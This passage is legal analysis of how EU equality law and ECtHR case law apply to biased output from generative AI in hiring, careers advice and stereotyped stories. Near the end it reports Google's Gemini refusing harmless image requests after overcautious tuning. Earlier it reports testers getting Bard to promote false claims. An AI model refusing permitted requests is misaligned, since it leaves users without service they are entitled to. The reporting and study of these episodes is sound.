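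The claimant should rely on the success rates. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court preferred comparing proportions within each sex to counting the people affected, and it asked whether a considerably smaller percentage of women than men could meet the condition. On that test, a court would probably find that 30 per cent is considerably smaller than 42 per cent, though no precedent guarantees it. The company's best reply would be that women make up a far smaller share of those who miss out than the 80 or 87 per cent in earlier cases.

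The result also depends on the number of conversations. With 100 men and 100 women, the range of plausible gaps (the 95 per cent confidence interval) runs from about minus 1 to 25 points, so the court could not rule out that men and women are treated alike. With 1,000 of each, it runs from about 8 to 16 points, and the whole range is compatible with a real disadvantage.

The company might also deny that technical training is better than the alternatives. A woman told about nursing instead of electronics has still received a suggestion, and a court should hesitate to rank the two occupations by prestige. The claimant could answer with figures on wages or vacancies, or could argue that the harm is the narrower choice offered to women. The second argument is stronger because it does not require the court to decide that nursing is a worse job. That argument would be weaker if the chatbot also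 narrowed men's choices, for instance by rarely mentioning nursing to them.

### Advice that nobody follows

The invented chatbot suggests technical training to 300 out of 1,000 women who use it. If it suggested training to women at the same rate as men, 420 would get the suggestion. If one in ten users acts on it, 12 women miss out on a place on a course because of the difference. If nobody acts on it, no woman loses a place, and the company will say that no one is worse off.

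Whether a difference in text is a legal harm depends on how the court defines the disadvantage. In *Essop*, the Home Office's lawyers argued that some claimants might have failed the test for reasons that had nothing to do with its effect on minorities. Lady Hale accepted that an employer may show that a particular candidate suffered no harm, for instance because they did not prepare or went to the wrong place. She also distinguished a group's potential disadvantage, which is that its members are more likely to fail, from the actual disadvantage an individual suffers by failing.

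If the disadvantage is the lost training place, a British claimant must have been deterred from applying for one, so a woman who had enrolled as an apprentice electrician before she used the chatbot would lose. If the disadvantage is the missing suggestion, she might still win, because she received poorer guidance whether or not she needed it.

For a careers service, the disadvantage is better defined as the missing suggestion. The directives protect access to vocational guidance as well as jobs, as the discussion of Austria's Berufsinfomat showed, and guidance is valuable because it lets people choose. *CHEZ* supports this definition, because the Court counted the difficulty of reading the meters as a disadvantage without asking how many residents had ever tried to read one. A company could object that users, unlike residents with only one meter, can ask another chatbot or a friend. That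 makes the harm less serious, but the Court does not require serious harm.

*O'Flynn* also weakens the argument that women are responsible for their own decisions. The father had chosen to bury his son in Ireland, and the British tribunal had asked whether the reasons for failing the condition mattered. The Court refused to consider a migrant worker's reasons for using freedom of movement because it saw them as purely subjective. The comparison is imperfect because freedom of movement is a right under EU law, and nobody has a similar right to follow or ignore a chatbot.

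Even under the wider definition, it matters whether people follow the advice. A woman who ignored it would probably receive little compensation, and a company can justify a small disadvantage more easily than a large one. Whether people followed the advice matters less when an equality body wants the careers service to correct its chatbot, because the body is seeking a change for future users.

### Wording that puts people off

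An employer may also use a model to write job advertisements. If a generated advertisement asks for "dominant, competitive" candidates, some women may not apply, even though it rejects nobody. In *Feryn*, the Court treated the director's remark as direct discrimination because it was openly about immigrants. The word "competitive" does not refer to any group, so a claimant would have to show that it discourages women more than men.

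Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, tested this with simulated applicants. They wrote 40 advertisements, some with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and others with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". They also wrote 20 pairs of advertisements for the same jobs, in which one version welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds and the other asked for a "polished professional style" and a "seamless cultural fit". Six small open-weight models played job seekers of a stated sex or ethnic group and rated their interest from one to ten. The version asking for style and fit reduced interest particularly among non-white personas.

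The models also acted as recruiters and rated how well each job suited a candidate. Competitive wording in an advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates, although the candidates' qualifications were identical. A job board that uses such a model might therefore recommend these jobs to women less often, and some women would not see the advertisements at all, whether or not the wording would have deterred them.

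This is weak evidence that real applicants stay away. A model that plays a Black job seeker reproduces what its training data suggest about such a person, and the study found that the explicit group label was the main cause of the differences. In the main comparison for sex, the job title changed along with the wording, from "Senior Sales Strategist" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so part of the effect may come from the job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite a 2011 study of human participants by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, which found that masculine wording reduced women's sense that they would belong in a job.

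A job advertisement is less directly connected to a loss than a summary or a piece of advice, because the reader, the recruiter and the employer all make decisions before anybody is hired. But it is easier to examine, since the employer publishes one fixed text that a court can read, while a chatbot's answers vary from user to user. A court that accepted the research on wording could apply *O'Flynn* and find the advertisement liable to discourage women without identifying a particular woman it had deterred. The employer could test whether the wording has this effect by publishing two versions of the advertisement and comparing who applies.

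## Stereotypes that disadvantage no identifiable person

A generated job advertisement can discourage a woman from applying, and she may miss out on a job as a result. A generated bedtime story about a female nurse and a male surgeon disadvantages no identifiable person. But if a model writes millions of these stories, women as a group may still be worse off, because children learn partly from stories what men and women do. Indirect discrimination law deals less well with this representational harm than with other harms from generated text.

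### Degrading sentences, skews and omissions

A degrading sentence is objectionable in itself. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, asked Google's chatbot Bard to promote 100 false and potentially harmful claims. Hacker and colleagues report that Bard did so in 96 cases, and in 78 it added no context that contradicted the claim. One answer included the claim that men are naturally better suited to leadership. The figures don't show how often ordinary users read such sentences, because the testers were trying to get bad answers and Google has since replaced the model.

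A skew is visible only across many texts. Suppose a model makes the surgeon a woman in 2 per cent of its stories about surgeons. A parent who reads one story about a male surgeon has no reason to object, since plenty of surgeons are men. But a child who hears 50 of these stories has a 36 per cent chance of never hearing about a female surgeon. A skew can also affect how a group is portrayed. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) examined pictures of people in various occupations from three image generators. The women looked younger and smiled more than the men, who had more neutral or angry expressions. Those generators are out of date, but a text model could do something similar by making its female surgeons kind and its male surgeons brilliant.

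Text can also stereotype by omission, when its wording leaves a group out. German has masculine and feminine words for most roles, such as *Kunde* and *Kundin* for a customer, and writers have traditionally used the masculine for everyone. A customer sued her savings bank because its forms used only masculine words for customers and account holders. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed her claim, reasoning that in general usage the masculine form can include people of any sex, so the bank had not put her at a disadvantage. The court also pointed out that legislation uses the same form. Hacker and colleagues infer that a later court could decide differently if usage changes, because the judgment relied on the masculine form still being common.

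The ruling probably allows a chatbot to address everyone as *Kunde*, but it does not allow every text that leaves a group out. In 2011 the Karlsruhe Higher Regional Court ruled in favour of a woman who had applied for a job advertised as *Geschäftsführer*, the masculine word for a managing director, because German law requires employers to advertise jobs neutrally. In 2021 a Frankfurt court found that the railway company Deutsche Bahn had discriminated against a non-binary customer by offering only "Mr" and "Ms" in its online shop. The savings bank's customer, by contrast, could bank like anyone else and did not have to describe herself as a man.

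Some public bodies are not allowed to use the more inclusive wording. In March 2024 Bavaria banned gender-inclusive signs, such as an asterisk inside a noun, in its schools and public agencies. A chatbot in a Bavarian tax office may therefore have to avoid a spelling that a company in Berlin uses to include everyone.

### Five premises for liability

To hold a company liable for indirect discrimination, a claimant would have to defend five statements:

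1. The portrayal harms the group.
2. The harm is a disadvantage in the legal sense.
3. The harm falls on this group more than on others.
4. The harm occurs in a field that the directives cover.
5. An apparently neutral practice produces the harm.

If all five are true, the company has to justify its practice. If any is false, the claim fails. The table gives the likely answers.

| Premise | Degrading sentence | Skew | Omission |
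|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the group | Yes | Plausible | Disputed |
| Disadvantage in law | Doubtful | Probably not | Not in Germany |
| Worse than for others | Yes | Depends on the baseline | Only if readers take the wording to exclude the group |
| Covered field | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually, in a service |
| Neutral practice | No | Yes | Yes |

There is some evidence that portrayals change what people believe. In a 2015 experiment that Hacker and colleagues cite, Kay and colleagues altered the proportion of women in image search results for various occupations. This shifted people's estimates of the real proportion by about seven per cent on average. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) suggests that stereotypes may have more influence when people experience generated content as real. But a claimant would have to connect the harm to one company's model, which would be difficult because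 children also learn about surgeons from television, schoolbooks and their own doctors. *O'Flynn* would help her, because a court can consider what a practice is liable to do. Even so, a court would find it much harder to see how a thousand stories affect girls' ambitions than why a funeral rule affects migrants.

The main obstacle to challenging skewed output is showing a legal disadvantage. EU equality law mostly protects access to things of value, and a skewed story doesn't deny anyone access to anything. Hacker and colleagues consider whether a run of white male chief executives in a model's output could influence hiring, and conclude that the link will often be too weak to prove. By contrast, the stigma in *CHEZ* came with a practical loss, and the offensive classification in the Danish housing case applied to districts where people lived.

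It is easy to show that a degrading sentence portrays one group worse than others, because it singles that group out. Whether an omission does so depends on how people read the masculine form, and the Federal Court of Justice thought that they read it as including women. To show it for a skew, somebody has to decide how many female surgeons there should have been.

Whether a directive covers a stereotype depends partly on where the text appears. A children's story may fall under the media exclusion. For a reading exercise that a school generates for its pupils, coverage depends on the ground of discrimination. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic discrimination in education, so a parent could complain that every surgeon in the exercise has a German name and every cleaner a Turkish one, but no directive would allow a complaint that every surgeon is a man.

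A skew easily meets the last condition, that the practice be apparently neutral. The request "write a story about a surgeon" mentions no sex, and the company offers the same service to everyone. Abiri and Towfigh (2026) disagree in *Epistemic Subordination*, arguing that the law can strike down a diploma requirement or a credit threshold, but that generative AI has no comparable rule to strike down because a biased output comes from the model's whole architecture. This objection would be serious if a claimant had to identify the part of the model that caused the bias, but she can challenge the use of the system as a whole, as Emre can, and *Essop* suggests that she need not explain the cause.

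A degrading sentence, in contrast, is not neutral, so the claimant cannot argue indirect discrimination and can only claim harassment. Bard's remark about men and leadership might not be severe enough to count as harassment.

### Four baselines for adequate representation

Hacker and colleagues list four ways to decide how often a group should appear. Groups can appear equally often, in proportion to their share of the population or of the occupation in question, according to a normative target such as a quota that society wants to meet but has not yet met, or at random.

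Suppose that women make up half of a country's population and 30 per cent of its surgeons, and that the health ministry wants to raise their share of surgeons to 40 per cent. Testers have two models each write 1,000 stories about a surgeon. The surgeon is a woman in 350 of Model A's stories and in 20 of Model B's.

| Baseline | Women expected | Model A (350) | Model B (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of women and men | 500 | 150 too few | 480 too few |
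| Share of the population | 500 | 150 too few | 480 too few |
| Share of the occupation | 300 | 50 too many | 280 too few |
| Normative target | 400 | 50 too few | 380 too few |
| Random choice between a woman and a man | 469 to 531 | Too few | Too few |

The last baseline is a range because random choices vary. If a coin toss decided each surgeon's sex, the number of women would fall between 469 and 531 in about 95 per cent of such tests. Random choice could also mean picking surgeons from the medical register. The expected number of women would then be about 300, and Model A would have too many. A few stories are very weak evidence, because a coin toss would produce three women or fewer in ten stories 17 per cent of the time.

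Even equal shares can mean different things. Hacker and colleagues describe this baseline as the same number of men, women and non-binary people, which would be 333 stories each. Model A would then have slightly too many women, far too many men and no non-binary surgeons.

Model B's output has too few women on every baseline, so a judge could condemn it without choosing a baseline. Hacker and colleagues simplify their analysis in the same way, by assuming a system that mentions almost only white men. The choice of baseline matters for models like Model A, which will become more common as developers correct the most obvious skews.

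Women's share of the occupation is the easiest baseline to defend as accurate, but it reproduces whatever kept women out of surgery in the past. Hacker and colleagues prefer technology that represents a more equitable society, while accepting that the right answer may differ between countries such as the United States, India and Mozambique. The right baseline also depends on the purpose of the text. A user who asks what a typical surgical team looks like wants the real proportions, but a parent who asks for a story loses nothing if half the surgeons are women. *The Ethics of Generative AI* separates objectionable bias from legitimate cultural specificity and creative variation, and a story set in a hospital in 1955 is an example of the latter.

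Comparison with reality can show that a stereotype is inaccurate, rather than favouring the status quo. In 2023 the Washington Post asked the image generator Stable Diffusion XL for pictures of a person receiving social services, and it produced only non-white people, most of them dark-skinned. Hacker and colleagues report that 63 per cent of people on food stamps in the United States were white and 27 per cent were Black.

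No baseline works well for small minorities. If a group makes up 0.5 per cent of the population, a model that matches this share exactly still has a 37 per cent chance of leaving the group out of all 200 stories in a test. A test of that size cannot distinguish a fair model from one that never mentions the group.

The directives contain none of these baselines. A judge who chose 50 or 30 per cent would be deciding what fiction should look like, and no legislator has given judges that task.

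### Negative stereotyping in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than EU equality law in protecting people from stereotypes that don't name anyone. It began doing so in *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012). Mustafa Aksu, who was of Roma origin, complained about an academic book on Turkey's Roma and two dictionaries that listed derogatory expressions containing the word "Gypsy". The Court held that negative stereotyping of a group, when it reaches "a certain level", can harm the group's sense of identity and its members' feelings of self-worth, and can therefore affect their private life, which Article 8 of the Convention protects. But it found no violation, because the Turkish courts had properly weighed Aksu's rights against the author's freedom of expression.

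Várnagy (2021), a legal scholar, notes that *Aksu* did not explain what this level depended on, and that three more cases came before the Court before it did so in *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria* (2021). That case concerned Volen Siderov, the leader of a Bulgarian nationalist party, who had claimed on television, on the radio, in speeches and in a book that Roma were terrorising Bulgarians and living at their expense. Two Roma journalists sued him under Bulgaria's anti-discrimination law and lost. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free online database of case law, three sets of factors determine whether stereotyping is serious enough:

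- the characteristics of the group, such as its size, vulnerability and history of stigmatisation
- the precise content of the statements, including how far they stereotype the whole group
- the form, context and reach of the statements, the position of the person who made them, and how far they affected a core aspect of the group's identity and dignity

No factor automatically outweighs the others. The Court found that Siderov's statements met the threshold, and that Bulgaria had violated Articles 8 and 14 because its courts had given the journalists no redress.

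The European Court of Human Rights reached the same result in *Behar and Gutman v. Bulgaria* (2021), in which two Jewish applicants complained about Siderov's antisemitic statements. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court considered the persecution of Jews, particularly during the Second World War, and Siderov's denial of the Holocaust. Herring and Robinson, in *A right to live without stigma?*, suggest that the concept of stigma best explains this line of cases.

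The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Budinova and Isaev v. Bulgaria* (2026) concerned two parliamentary speeches in which party leader Valeri Simeonov called some Roma "brutalised humanoids". He had said several times that he meant only part of the Roma community. The Court gave this little weight because the public would have taken away the overall hostile impression instead of analysing the text. It also accepted that speeches could have a serious impact without being part of a sustained campaign. *Case of Asen Asenov v. Bulgaria* (2026), a companion judgment issued the same day, found that Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court had also failed to protect a Roma applicant.

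If a chatbot answers a question about Roma with a paragraph about theft and benefit fraud, the group's history and the answer's content would support finding a violation of private life. Writing "some Roma" would not necessarily change that. The speaker's position weighs against a violation, because the Court stressed that national politicians can influence voters, and a chatbot holds no office. The answer's reach is uncertain, since each user reads it alone but thousands may receive something similar.

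The cases are less helpful to claimants who challenge a skew across many texts. The Court considered Siderov's repeated statements together, so a claimant could argue that hundreds of stories with a Roma thief also form one message. But the Court has found violations only in cases involving virulent language. Stories that never include a Roma surgeon, or bank forms that call every customer *Kunde*, are far less severe.

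Even after a serious insult, the complaint in Strasbourg would be against the state, not the model company. The Court explained in *Budinova and Chaprazov* that the complaint concerned the Bulgarian courts' refusal to provide redress for Siderov's statements, not the statements themselves. Article 8 also obliges states to protect private life in relations between private parties. If a national court dismisses a harassment claim against a chatbot company without weighing the user's private life against freedom of expression, the state may have violated the Convention.

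This can still change how national courts apply equality law. In 2019 Bulgaria's Supreme Court of Cassation, ruling on the claim about Simeonov's speeches, held that harassment requires specific consequences for the claimant personally, such as being threatened or refused a job or a flat. Few people could show that after reading a chatbot's answer. The Supreme Administrative Court had sometimes interpreted harassment more broadly. It found harassment in 2009 when a mayor said that a Roma neighbourhood would be more dangerous than a rubbish dump, and in 2016 when an IT expert in the presidential administration used a derogatory term for Roma in a file name. These rulings suggest that a few words can amount to harassment even when they are not about a particular person and lead to no decision.

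The Strasbourg route is slow, however. Simeonov gave his first speech in December 2014 and the Court ruled in May 2026, by which time a company would have replaced its model many times. The applicants received no money because the judges considered the finding of a violation sufficient.

### Whether the law should cover more

Hacker and colleagues conclude that harmful stereotypes, unbalanced portrayals and non-inclusive language mostly do not violate current equality law, which they want to extend. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court held that racially separate schools were unequal, and therefore unconstitutional, even if their buildings, curricula and teachers were equally good. The Court's reasons included an intangible injury, the feeling of inferiority that segregation gave Black children. Hacker and colleagues argue that a group may similarly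 suffer when everyone can use an AI model but its design shows that nobody had that group in mind, though they do not equate the two harms.

The analogy supports only one of the five premises, that an intangible harm can be a legal disadvantage. The children in *Brown* were identifiable, the state had assigned them to schools, and white children in other schools were an obvious comparator. Stories about surgeons have none of these features. Even if EU law followed *Brown*, a claimant would still need a baseline and a field the law covers.

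Widening the covered fields would not be enough either, as Belgian law illustrates. In Crowell & Moring's *Why Are They All So Hot?* (2024), two lawyers tested how the image generator DALL-E portrayed gay men. It drew young, fit, well-groomed men, and little changed when they asked it to remove the stereotypes. Belgium's anti-discrimination law covers sexual orientation, but the lawyers concluded that it does not prohibit stereotyped depictions as such. Its criminal provision on public incitement to hatred requires malicious intent, which is hard to establish from a cheerful picture of a Pride parade. They expect better data and pressure from outside the law to achieve more. When they asked several chatbots for a representative description of a queer person, the chatbots avoided giving one and stressed the community's diversity. This is reassuring about direct questions, but it does not show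 how the same models would write a gay character in a story.

Riccardo de Caria doubts that the EU needs new rules. *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, analyses the AI Act together with equality law and finds that the Act's provisions on discrimination tend not to cover generative AI, while its provisions on generative AI tend not to cover discrimination. Discriminatory output therefore remains unlawful only where equality law already prohibited it. De Caria looks for remedies in markets as well as in law. Hacker and colleagues describe the current law similarly, and the two sides differ mainly over whether lawful stereotypes are a gap that legislators should close.

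Freedom of expression is the main reason for leaving the law as it is. Article 10 of the Convention protects the right to receive ideas as well as to express them, so users have an interest in what a model may write for them. Hacker and colleagues accept that the law should allow some criticism of protected groups in political discussion. They regard the current requirement of a connection to a disadvantageous act or a hostile environment as one way to strike the balance. A ban on harmful stereotypes would also give companies little guidance if judges cannot agree on when a politician's speech is hateful, and cautious companies would probably block legitimate answers too. Sottiaux, in *Conflicting Conceptions of Hate Speech in the ECtHR's Case Law*, argues that the Strasbourg court already uses two conflicting tests for the same kinds of speech. One asks only whether speech has a "bad tendency",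 a test that Sottiaux thinks governments can abuse to silence dissent.

Abiri and Towfigh would regulate how companies build models instead of what the models write. They argue that training on internet text makes the majority's language and assumptions the default, and that later corrections change a model's output without altering what it has learned. They therefore want the law to cover training data, alignment methods (training that steers a model towards human values) and model architecture. They cite a proposal by Feng and colleagues to combine a general model with smaller ones trained for particular communities as evidence that this is feasible.

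An advantage of their approach is that no authority would have to ban particular sentences. But Hacker and colleagues, who also want stricter rules on training data, think it is practically impossible to predict a model's output from its training data alone. A regulator would still have to test the answers to find out whether a rule had worked. Current law could also reach some of the harm that Abiri and Towfigh describe. They cite a benchmark on which leading models answered 80.7 per cent of questions correctly in English and 57 per cent in Yoruba. A Yoruba speaker who pays for a chatbot and gets worse answers has received a poorer service, and could at least argue indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

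Skewed output may be easier than degrading sentences to regulate without restricting expression. Hacker and colleagues suggest that models could randomly vary the sex or ethnic background of the people they portray, and that deployers could choose how inclusive the output should be above a legal minimum, but they consider rules that mandate specific inclusive content largely unsuitable for general law. A law could leave alone a parent's request for a story about a surgeon called Peter and apply only when the parent does not specify the surgeon's sex, so it would not override anything the parent had asked for. Such corrections can produce absurd results in historical settings, which a company could cite to justify doing nothing. A legislator would also have to decide whether the surgeon should be a woman in 30, 40 or 50 per cent of the stories.

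## Objective justification: aim, suitability and necessity

Emre can show that the summaries cost him an interview, and a woman can show that a careers chatbot gave her narrower guidance by steering her away from technical jobs. The company can still win both cases if it had a good enough reason for its practice. This defence is of little use if the chatbot advised the woman differently because of her sex, since that would be direct discrimination.

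### The four steps of the test

The German department store Bilka paid part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full-time for at least 15 years out of 20. Most of its part-timers were women. Bilka wanted to employ fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz* (1986), the Court of Justice held that such a practice can be lawful if it meets a real need of the business and is appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. The equality directives now express this as a legitimate aim pursued by appropriate and necessary means.

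The Court set out a fourth step, a fair balance, in *CHEZ*, a case about electricity meters hung out of reach in a Roma district. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-83/14 / Judgment* (2015) reproduces the ruling. Protecting the network and recording consumption were legitimate aims, but the Bulgarian court had to check whether other suitable means would restrict the residents less. Even if it found none, the practice would be unjustified if the high meters excessively harmed the residents' interest in reading their own consumption and having electricity without stigma. The European Court of Justice (2015) indicated that the practice seemed disproportionate even if residents had tampered with the meters.

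The company also needs evidence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *CHEZ*, the electricity company had to prove that people had tampered with meters in the district and that the risk still existed. Calling this common knowledge was not enough. In *WABE* (2021), a case about a German nursery operator that banned religious signs at work, the Court held that an employer's mere wish to appear neutral did not justify the ban. The employer had to show a genuine need and apply the rule consistently.

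In *Hill* (1998), a case about Irish civil servants who had shared jobs, the Court held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. Soakell (2021) explains that the English Court of Appeal has since refined this rule, and an employer that needs to balance its books may now have a defence, though one that only wants to save money still does not. The English ruling does not bind courts in the EU, and the two situations are hard to tell apart because almost any saving helps to balance the books.

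### The steps applied to the hiring summaries

The logistics company can easily name saving time as an aim. Its one recruiter would need 50 hours to read 600 applications at five minutes each. The summaries are suitable because they save most of that time. Courts rarely demand more at this step, and in *CHEZ* the Court accepted that hanging the meters out of reach was a suitable way to prevent tampering. But the company also wants to find good team leaders, and a summary that leaves out Emre's two years in charge of a night shift works against that aim.

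Necessity is the hardest requirement for the company to meet. Deleting the phrase about polished communication cut the gap in invitation rates from eight points to three without slowing down the summaries, so to justify the phrase, the company would have to show that warehouse team leaders need polished German.

Because of the remaining three-point gap, about six of the 200 applicants of foreign origin miss an interview. If no other prompt or model removes this gap, the court must weigh those six interviews against up to 50 hours of reading. The company would have a stronger case if it had 60,000 applications instead of 600.

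### The aim of a general-purpose model

A deployer usually has a specific task, and a court can judge the model's output against it. A provider that offers one model for recipes, computer code and career advice can say only that its aim is to be useful to everybody. That aim is legitimate, but a court cannot tell whether a tendency to give women timid career advice is necessary to achieve it without knowing which use the provider means.

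One solution is to divide the general aim into particular uses, such as career advice, and ask what each requires to be done well. For career advice, the provider then has to answer the same question as a careers service. It cannot rely on the model's other uses, such as writing recipes, because they do not require the model to discourage women.

The provider's best argument on necessity is that it cannot change the model for one use alone. Further training that improves career advice may make the model worse at medical questions, and only the provider can measure the damage. This can be an obstacle to some remedies, but a provider can also add an instruction that applies only when someone asks about careers, which leaves answers on other subjects unchanged. The provider's scale also counts against it when the court balances the interests, since a small disadvantage in each conversation affects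 millions of people.

High user ratings are a poor justification for a provider's biased answers. If users prefer advice that matches their stereotypes, a company that gives it to them is serving the prejudice that the law is supposed to counter.

### The defence that the text mirrors society

A company may argue that its model only describes the world as it is. Few electricians are women, so a model that learned from real texts will rarely suggest the trade to a woman.

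Hacker and colleagues reject this defence because non-discrimination law exists to stop people from using custom or the status quo to justify repeating historical bias. They would require developers at least to make reasonable efforts, such as adding more varied examples to the training data. Their argument concerns direct discrimination, which is harder to justify, so it does not by itself rule out the defence in an indirect discrimination claim.

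*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a 2021 study of fairness tests under EU law by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, takes as its main example the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 when the pandemic prevented pupils from sitting their exams. The algorithm adjusted grades to match each school's past results, so brilliant pupils at weak schools received lower grades than they deserved. Black, Asian and other minority ethnic pupils suffered disproportionately. The algorithm worked as its designers intended and reproduced past results well. After a public outcry, the authorities replaced its grades with those the teachers had predicted, but this did not address why some schools had done badly for years.

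Many technical tests of fairness miss bias that is already in the training data. Suppose careers advisers recommended engineering to 40 of every 100 boys with good mathematics grades and to 10 of every 100 girls with the same grades. Software that copies these decisions exactly makes no errors when measured against them, so it passes any test that compares error rates for boys and girls. Wachter and colleagues call a test "bias preserving" if software that perfectly reproduces its training data always passes it, and they classify 13 of 20 common tests this way. A test that compares how often boys and girls get the recommendation would show the gap.

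They argue that a company which relies on a bias-preserving test, in a field with an established and unjustified disparity, may give claimants evidence of discrimination and would then have to justify the disparity. Their argument concerns decisions about individuals, but it also applies to text generators. A model that perfectly predicted its training texts would reproduce the writers' assumptions about women and electrical work, so its accuracy cannot show that those assumptions are fair.

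*The Ethics of Generative AI* notes that models can amplify stereotypes as well as reproduce them. If women make up 5 per cent of apprentice electricians and the chatbot suggests the trade to 1 per cent of women who would suit it, the company cannot even claim that the chatbot reflects reality.

The defence is sound when a user asks how many electricians are women. But when a school leaver asks what she should train for, the number of women who became electricians in the past is little evidence of whether she would be a good one.

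### The defences of quality and accuracy

A deployer may argue that it chose the best model available. The court would need to know what the model is best at, because a high score on mathematics problems does not show that it summarises care notes fairly. In *CHEZ*, the Bulgarian equality body pointed out that other electricity companies had returned their meters to normal height and used other methods against tampering. A claimant can similarly point to competing models. In Rickman's study, Llama 3's output did not show the differences between men and women that Gemma's did. Both models were free to download, so a council that used Gemma would struggle to prove that it had no alternative.

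A certificate showing that the model passed a fairness test is also weak support for a justification. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) presents four case studies in which a system passes common fairness tests but still discriminates in practice.

The claim that a correction would make answers less accurate is more serious, because it is sometimes true. In *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with a fairness constraint on three standard datasets about reoffending, income and law students, and the constraint affected performance differently in each. The classifiers did not generate text, but the result suggests that a company cannot rely on a general rule that fairness reduces accuracy and has to measure any loss for its own task.

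A provider that relies on accuracy as its aim also has to say what accuracy means. In career advice, an accurate answer gets the entry requirements, wages and vacancies right and suits what the user has said about herself. None of this becomes less accurate when the chatbot mentions apprenticeships to more women. But making summaries of medical notes more alike can make them less accurate. If a filter removed every diagnosis, the summaries for Mr and Mrs Smith would match, but both would be useless to the care manager. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that a bank that blindly approves loans for equal proportions of two groups may lend to people who cannot repay, and that their bankruptcies would deepen the inequality.

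### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The necessity step requires the court to compare the practice with an alternative. A company that uses a text generator has several options, and each can fail in a different way.

The easiest alternative is to change the model's instructions. A deployer can do this in an afternoon, for example by telling the chatbot to suggest occupations from several fields to everyone. The deployer can also change how it uses the model, for example by having it describe one applicant at a time instead of comparing them, which should reduce dialect bias. But instructions do not remove what the model has learned, and a later update may weaken their effect.

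Further training can change the model more thoroughly. The provider, or a deployer with the necessary access, trains the model on examples in which equally qualified men and women receive equally ambitious advice. This costs more, and it can damage the model's other abilities or correct its advice only in situations that resemble the examples.

A filter checks the finished text and blocks or rewrites it. Filters are good at catching insults but not omissions, because a summary that leaves out Emre's night shift contains no offensive word. They can also be crude. According to Hacker and colleagues, Google responded to its photo software's racist labelling of black people as gorillas by removing that label, so the software could no longer recognise real gorillas.

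A deployer that rents its model over the internet can easily switch to another, but it has to repeat its tests because the new model may treat women better and dialect speakers worse.

A human reviewer who sees only one finished summary at a time cannot tell that women's summaries are shorter on average. The reviewer needs the original applications, regular figures for each group and enough time to use them.

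### Who can afford the search

In the United States, the search for a less discriminatory alternative often decides the case. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) examines this search under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. The applicant first shows that a practice affects groups differently, and the employer then shows that the practice serves an important business need. The applicant must then prove that the employer could have met the same need with a less discriminatory practice, without undue hardship.

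Cen and colleagues describe how an applicant would fail. She cannot collect enough data or pay for the computing power to train a comparable model. The employer or developer refuses to share the training data or the model, citing trade secrets, and the judge upholds the refusal. Mathematical methods for finding which alternatives are possible were designed for tables of data and work poorly on free text and video.

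Cen and colleagues estimate whether a better model exists without building it. On a chart with prediction error on one axis and the gap between groups on the other, the best models form a boundary, the Pareto frontier, where nobody can reduce the gap without increasing the error. If the employer's model lies far from this boundary, there must be fairer models that predict equally well. They derived a formula for how the boundary moves as models grow. The applicant could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and calculate where the boundary lies for a model as large as the employer's.

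She would still need the employer to provide a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The method has so far worked in simulations with synthetic data, and it covers yes-or-no decisions. It would cover an employer's use of a language model to accept or reject applicants, but not a chatbot's open-ended advice, which has no single error rate to plot.

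The American setting also limits what the study implies for Europe. Under the EU directives, the company has to prove that its means were necessary, so a claimant need not build or prove an alternative, though her case will be stronger if she can point to one.

The simplest alternatives for a text generator are cheap to test because they require no training. Suppose a careers service tries five versions of its chatbot on 2,000 stored messages. If each answer uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost €5, the 10,000 answers cost €100. Paying experts to judge a sample of them costs more, but a public office can afford it. A claimant could run the same test on a public chatbot, but without the stored messages or the system prompt. Only the provider can test changes to the training, which is another reason to involve it in the case.

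### Corrections that overshoot

Google's Gemini chatbot is an example of a correction that went wrong. In February 2024, soon after it began to draw people, users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others reported that it refused to draw white people. On 22 February Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes the next day. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. In late August 2024 Google began letting Gemini draw people again, at first for paying subscribers and with a new image model. By 2025 the feature was widely available.

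Google's correction was unsuitable because it ignored what the user had asked for. Companies can cite the episode against corrections in general, but it does not prove that all corrections do harm. A test with a few dozen historical requests would probably have exposed the problem, and Google restored the feature within about six months. A court should therefore expect a company to test its corrections, not excuse it from making them.

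The two faults also differ in law. An inaccurate picture of a soldier is a bad answer, but it puts nobody at a disadvantage. A chatbot that draws a Black family on request but refuses to draw a white one comes closer to direct discrimination in providing a service. The company could reply that it refuses everyone who makes this request, whatever their own origin.

The same problem arises when a company corrects advice or decisions. If it adjusts a chatbot so that a woman's name no longer lowers her chance of receiving a suggestion, it only stops discriminating. But if it tells the chatbot to favour women over men who write the same message, it treats those men less favourably because of their sex. It then needs the exception for positive action, which lets member states keep or adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected ground. Some national laws, such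 as Germany's, extend this exception to private employers, but a company cannot assume it may invent such measures itself.

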